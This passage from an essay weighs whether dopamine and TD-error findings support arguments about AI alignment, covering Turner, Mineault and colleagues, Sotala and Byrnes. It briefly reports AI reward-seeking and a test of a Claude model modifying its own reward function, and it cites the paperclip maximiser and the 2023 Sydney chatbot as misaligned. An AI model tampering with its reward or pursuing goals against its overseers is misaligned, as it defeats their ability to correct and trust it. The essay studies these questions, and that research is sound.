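Turner's argument relies very little on the brain. It mainly concerns algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, and anyone can check what reward does in those by reading the mathematics. People serve as an illustration, but an awkward one, because some do pursue pleasure for its own sake and because people plan, which REINFORCE doesn't. Critics replied that the argument fails for AI systems that search through possible futures for the one with the most reward. Turner expects his conclusions to hold for many planning systems too, but agrees that the type of algorithm affects which motives a learner develops.

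Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that AI would learn as people do. People come to love their friends long before they hear that the brain has a reward system, so early in life they have few thoughts about reward that learning could strengthen. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before anyone starts to train it with rewards. Turner still doesn't expect reward-seeking to arise spontaneously from this kind of training, and he points to a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a Claude model almost never modified its own reward function, even after training that nudged it in that direction.

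He kept the same learning rule in both versions of his argument, and his forecast shifted only because he changed his view of the learner's earlier experience.

### Reading rewards from dopamine

Mineault and colleagues make the argument that relies most on the dopamine findings. They want to identify the brain's reward function so that engineers can give AI systems its desirable parts and leave out things like aggression and the pursuit of power. Their example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. If the AI had drives that fade once satisfied, as hunger does, it would get less and less reward from each additional paperclip and would probably stop.

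They don't propose to copy people wholesale. People wage wars and favour their own groups, as they acknowledge, so the plan is to select.

One of their three methods uses dopamine directly. If the neurons signal the TD error, and you know the learner's predictions, you can solve the formula for the reward:

r = δ − γV(next) + V(current)

But you can work out the rewards from the errors only if you know the predictions. In the earlier example, a trained monkey sees a light, waits and gets juice. With γ = 1, the errors are +1 at the light, 0 during the delay and 0 at the juice. These errors fit a monkey that likes juice and has learned that the light predicts it, with r = 1 for the juice and V = 1 during the delay. They fit equally well a monkey that likes the light, doesn't care about juice and predicts nothing, with r = 1 for the light and V = 0 throughout.

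An experimenter can tell these monkeys apart by withholding the juice, since only the first monkey will show a dip. Recording the first trial would also work, because all the predictions are still 0 then. Neither test is practical for the rewards that matter most to alignment, such as friendship and fairness. Nobody can record a person's first encounter with these, or remove one expected reward at a time from an ordinary life.

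A mistake like confusing the light with the juice could be dangerous in an AI. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want as a means to something else. An AI rewarded for the light itself would collect lights. With human rewards, the same mistake might be treating money as an end in itself.

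The method also requires the signal to be close to an exact TD error. If dopamine follows ANCCR, the formula's results have no particular meaning. If Louie's normalisation account is right, the results differ from neuron to neuron. An unexpected reward of 20 produces a response only 3% larger than a reward of 10 in a neuron with σ = 2, but two and a half times as large in a neuron with σ = 20. It is unclear which response shows how much the animal wants the bigger reward.

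Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the method is difficult because dopamine signals differ between neurons and depend on the animal's internal state, and because rewards change over time. Water is highly rewarding when you're thirsty but stops being rewarding once you've drunk enough, and what rewards a child may not reward an adult. They describe songbirds as the best-understood case of a learned standard. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then signal errors measured against that memory. This shows that a brain can turn something it learned from others into a reward, but a memorized song is very different from a human sense of justice.

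Their other two methods don't depend on TD errors. One traces the wiring that carries reward signals to the dopamine neurons. The other is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. It has so far worked mainly on small problems, and it requires an assumption about how rational the learner is.

A related proposal is to work out the brain's objectives by training networks on various tasks and seeing which come to resemble the brain. Here too, different objectives can give the same result. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts equally well, although the listeners were presumably not translating from German. On nine sets of visual brain data, the resemblance between models and brains had barely improved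 in six years.

Kaj Sotala's definition of human values, meant to help an AI learn them, also depends closely on which algorithm the brain uses. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines them as the mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which requires the brain to have one. If people instead chose by something like REINFORCE, which can work without a value function, the definition would not refer to anything, even though people would still have values.

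### What survives if dopamine does something else

| Argument | What it needs from the brain | If dopamine neurons don't signal TD errors |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: AGI built on reinforcement learning and planning will tend to be ruthless | A reason why people are an exception | Survives |
| Byrnes: human social drives could guide the design of an AI's rewards | Innate rewards that shape learned motives | Survives if another signal carries the rewards |
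| Shard theory: crude rewards build rich values | A process that strengthens whatever led to a reward | Survives |
| Turner: trained AI won't primarily want reward | Almost nothing | Survives |
| Sotala: human values encode a value function | A value function | Survives only if the brain computes values in some other way |
| Mineault and colleagues: dopamine can reveal the brain's rewards | TD errors in fairly exact form | Fails, though their other methods remain |

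The most debated alignment arguments make little use of the detailed dopamine findings, and none depends on distributional reinforcement learning. They rely on the looser claim, which psychologists could have made a century ago, that brains learn from something like reward.

### Do today's AI systems learn this way?

An argument from brains to machines also requires the machine to share the brain feature that the argument relies on. A program with a TD error in its code certainly does, because an engineer put it there. Several groups are trying to build general AI mainly from reinforcement learning and planning, and Byrnes lists David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Richard Sutton's Oak Lab as examples.

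Language models are a harder case. They first learn to imitate an enormous amount of human text, and developers then train them with rewards, such as for solving maths problems correctly. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), also by Byrnes, argues that most of their ability comes from imitation, because each hour of computation conveys far more information there than in reward training. He estimates that reward training might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of the computation.

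Suppose imitation raises a model's chance of solving some problem from practically zero to 0.1%, and reward training then raises it to 90%. Reward training makes the model useful, but it multiplies the chance by only 900, while imitation multiplies it by a far larger number.

One commenter objected that this measures the wrong thing, because facts about pastry shops take up a lot of information and don't affect safety, whereas a goal might take up very little and matter enormously. Byrnes called the commenter's overall position very reasonable. He thinks imitation gives a model some human niceness, which reward training gradually dilutes, though he doesn't know how fast. Imitation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. By his account, Microsoft's 2023 Sydney chatbot learned by imitation alone and was badly misaligned, though in a recognizably human way.

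The reward training often looks unlike TD learning. GRPO has no learned value function, and *RL in Name Only* argues that the usual way of setting up the problem hardly needs reinforcement learning. In that setup, the model's situation is just the text it has written so far, so nothing in the outside world responds to what it does. No one has shown that a language model uses its internal value-related signals to learn, as an animal uses dopamine. Arguments that require the brain's learning rule therefore have weak support when applied to today's language models, whether their conclusions are hopeful or alarming.

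### Multiplying the links

An argument from a dopamine match to a conclusion about AI has at least three steps. The probabilities here are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

| Link | Probability | Result if this link alone were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The signature in the recordings reflects the computation | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| The AI system in question shares that computation | 0.5 | 0.24 |
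| The computation fixes the property the argument needs, such as kindness | 0.3 | 0.40 |

The chance that all three links hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. Neuroscientists have worked on the first link for decades, but proving it would raise the total only to 0.15. Proving the third, the least likely of the three, would raise it to 0.40. Dopamine recordings provide the least evidence about that link.

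That 12% is the chance that this argument for the conclusion works, which is different from the chance that the conclusion is true. If you would give the conclusion a 30% chance were the argument to fail, your overall confidence should be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.3, or about 38%, so the match raises your confidence by about eight percentage points.

Claiming a looser resemblance may not strengthen the argument. Brains almost certainly learn from some reward-like signal, and many more AI systems share that feature. But that resemblance also tells us less about how a system will turn out. Multiplying 0.98 and 0.9 for the first two links by 0.1 for the third gives about 0.09, slightly lower than before.

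The same arithmetic applies whether the conclusion is comforting or alarming. An optimist can say that people learn from crude rewards and become kind, so machines may too. A pessimist can say that people show how powerful such learning is, and that it would make people ruthless without a peculiar set of innate drives, which machines will lack. Both arguments use the same first two links. If a new recording raised the first link from 0.8 to 0.9, both arguments would become one-eighth stronger, and their relative strength would not change.

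Shard theory and Byrnes's account differ on the third link, which researchers can study in machines without recording from neurons. They could train many systems with the same learning rule, change the rewards in some and the experience in others, and see which motives appear when the systems face choices not covered in training. Shard theory implies that different reward histories should produce different, fairly stable motives. Byrnes's account implies that simple rewards should make systems that plan indifferent to people, whatever their history, until someone finds a reward function that works more like ours.
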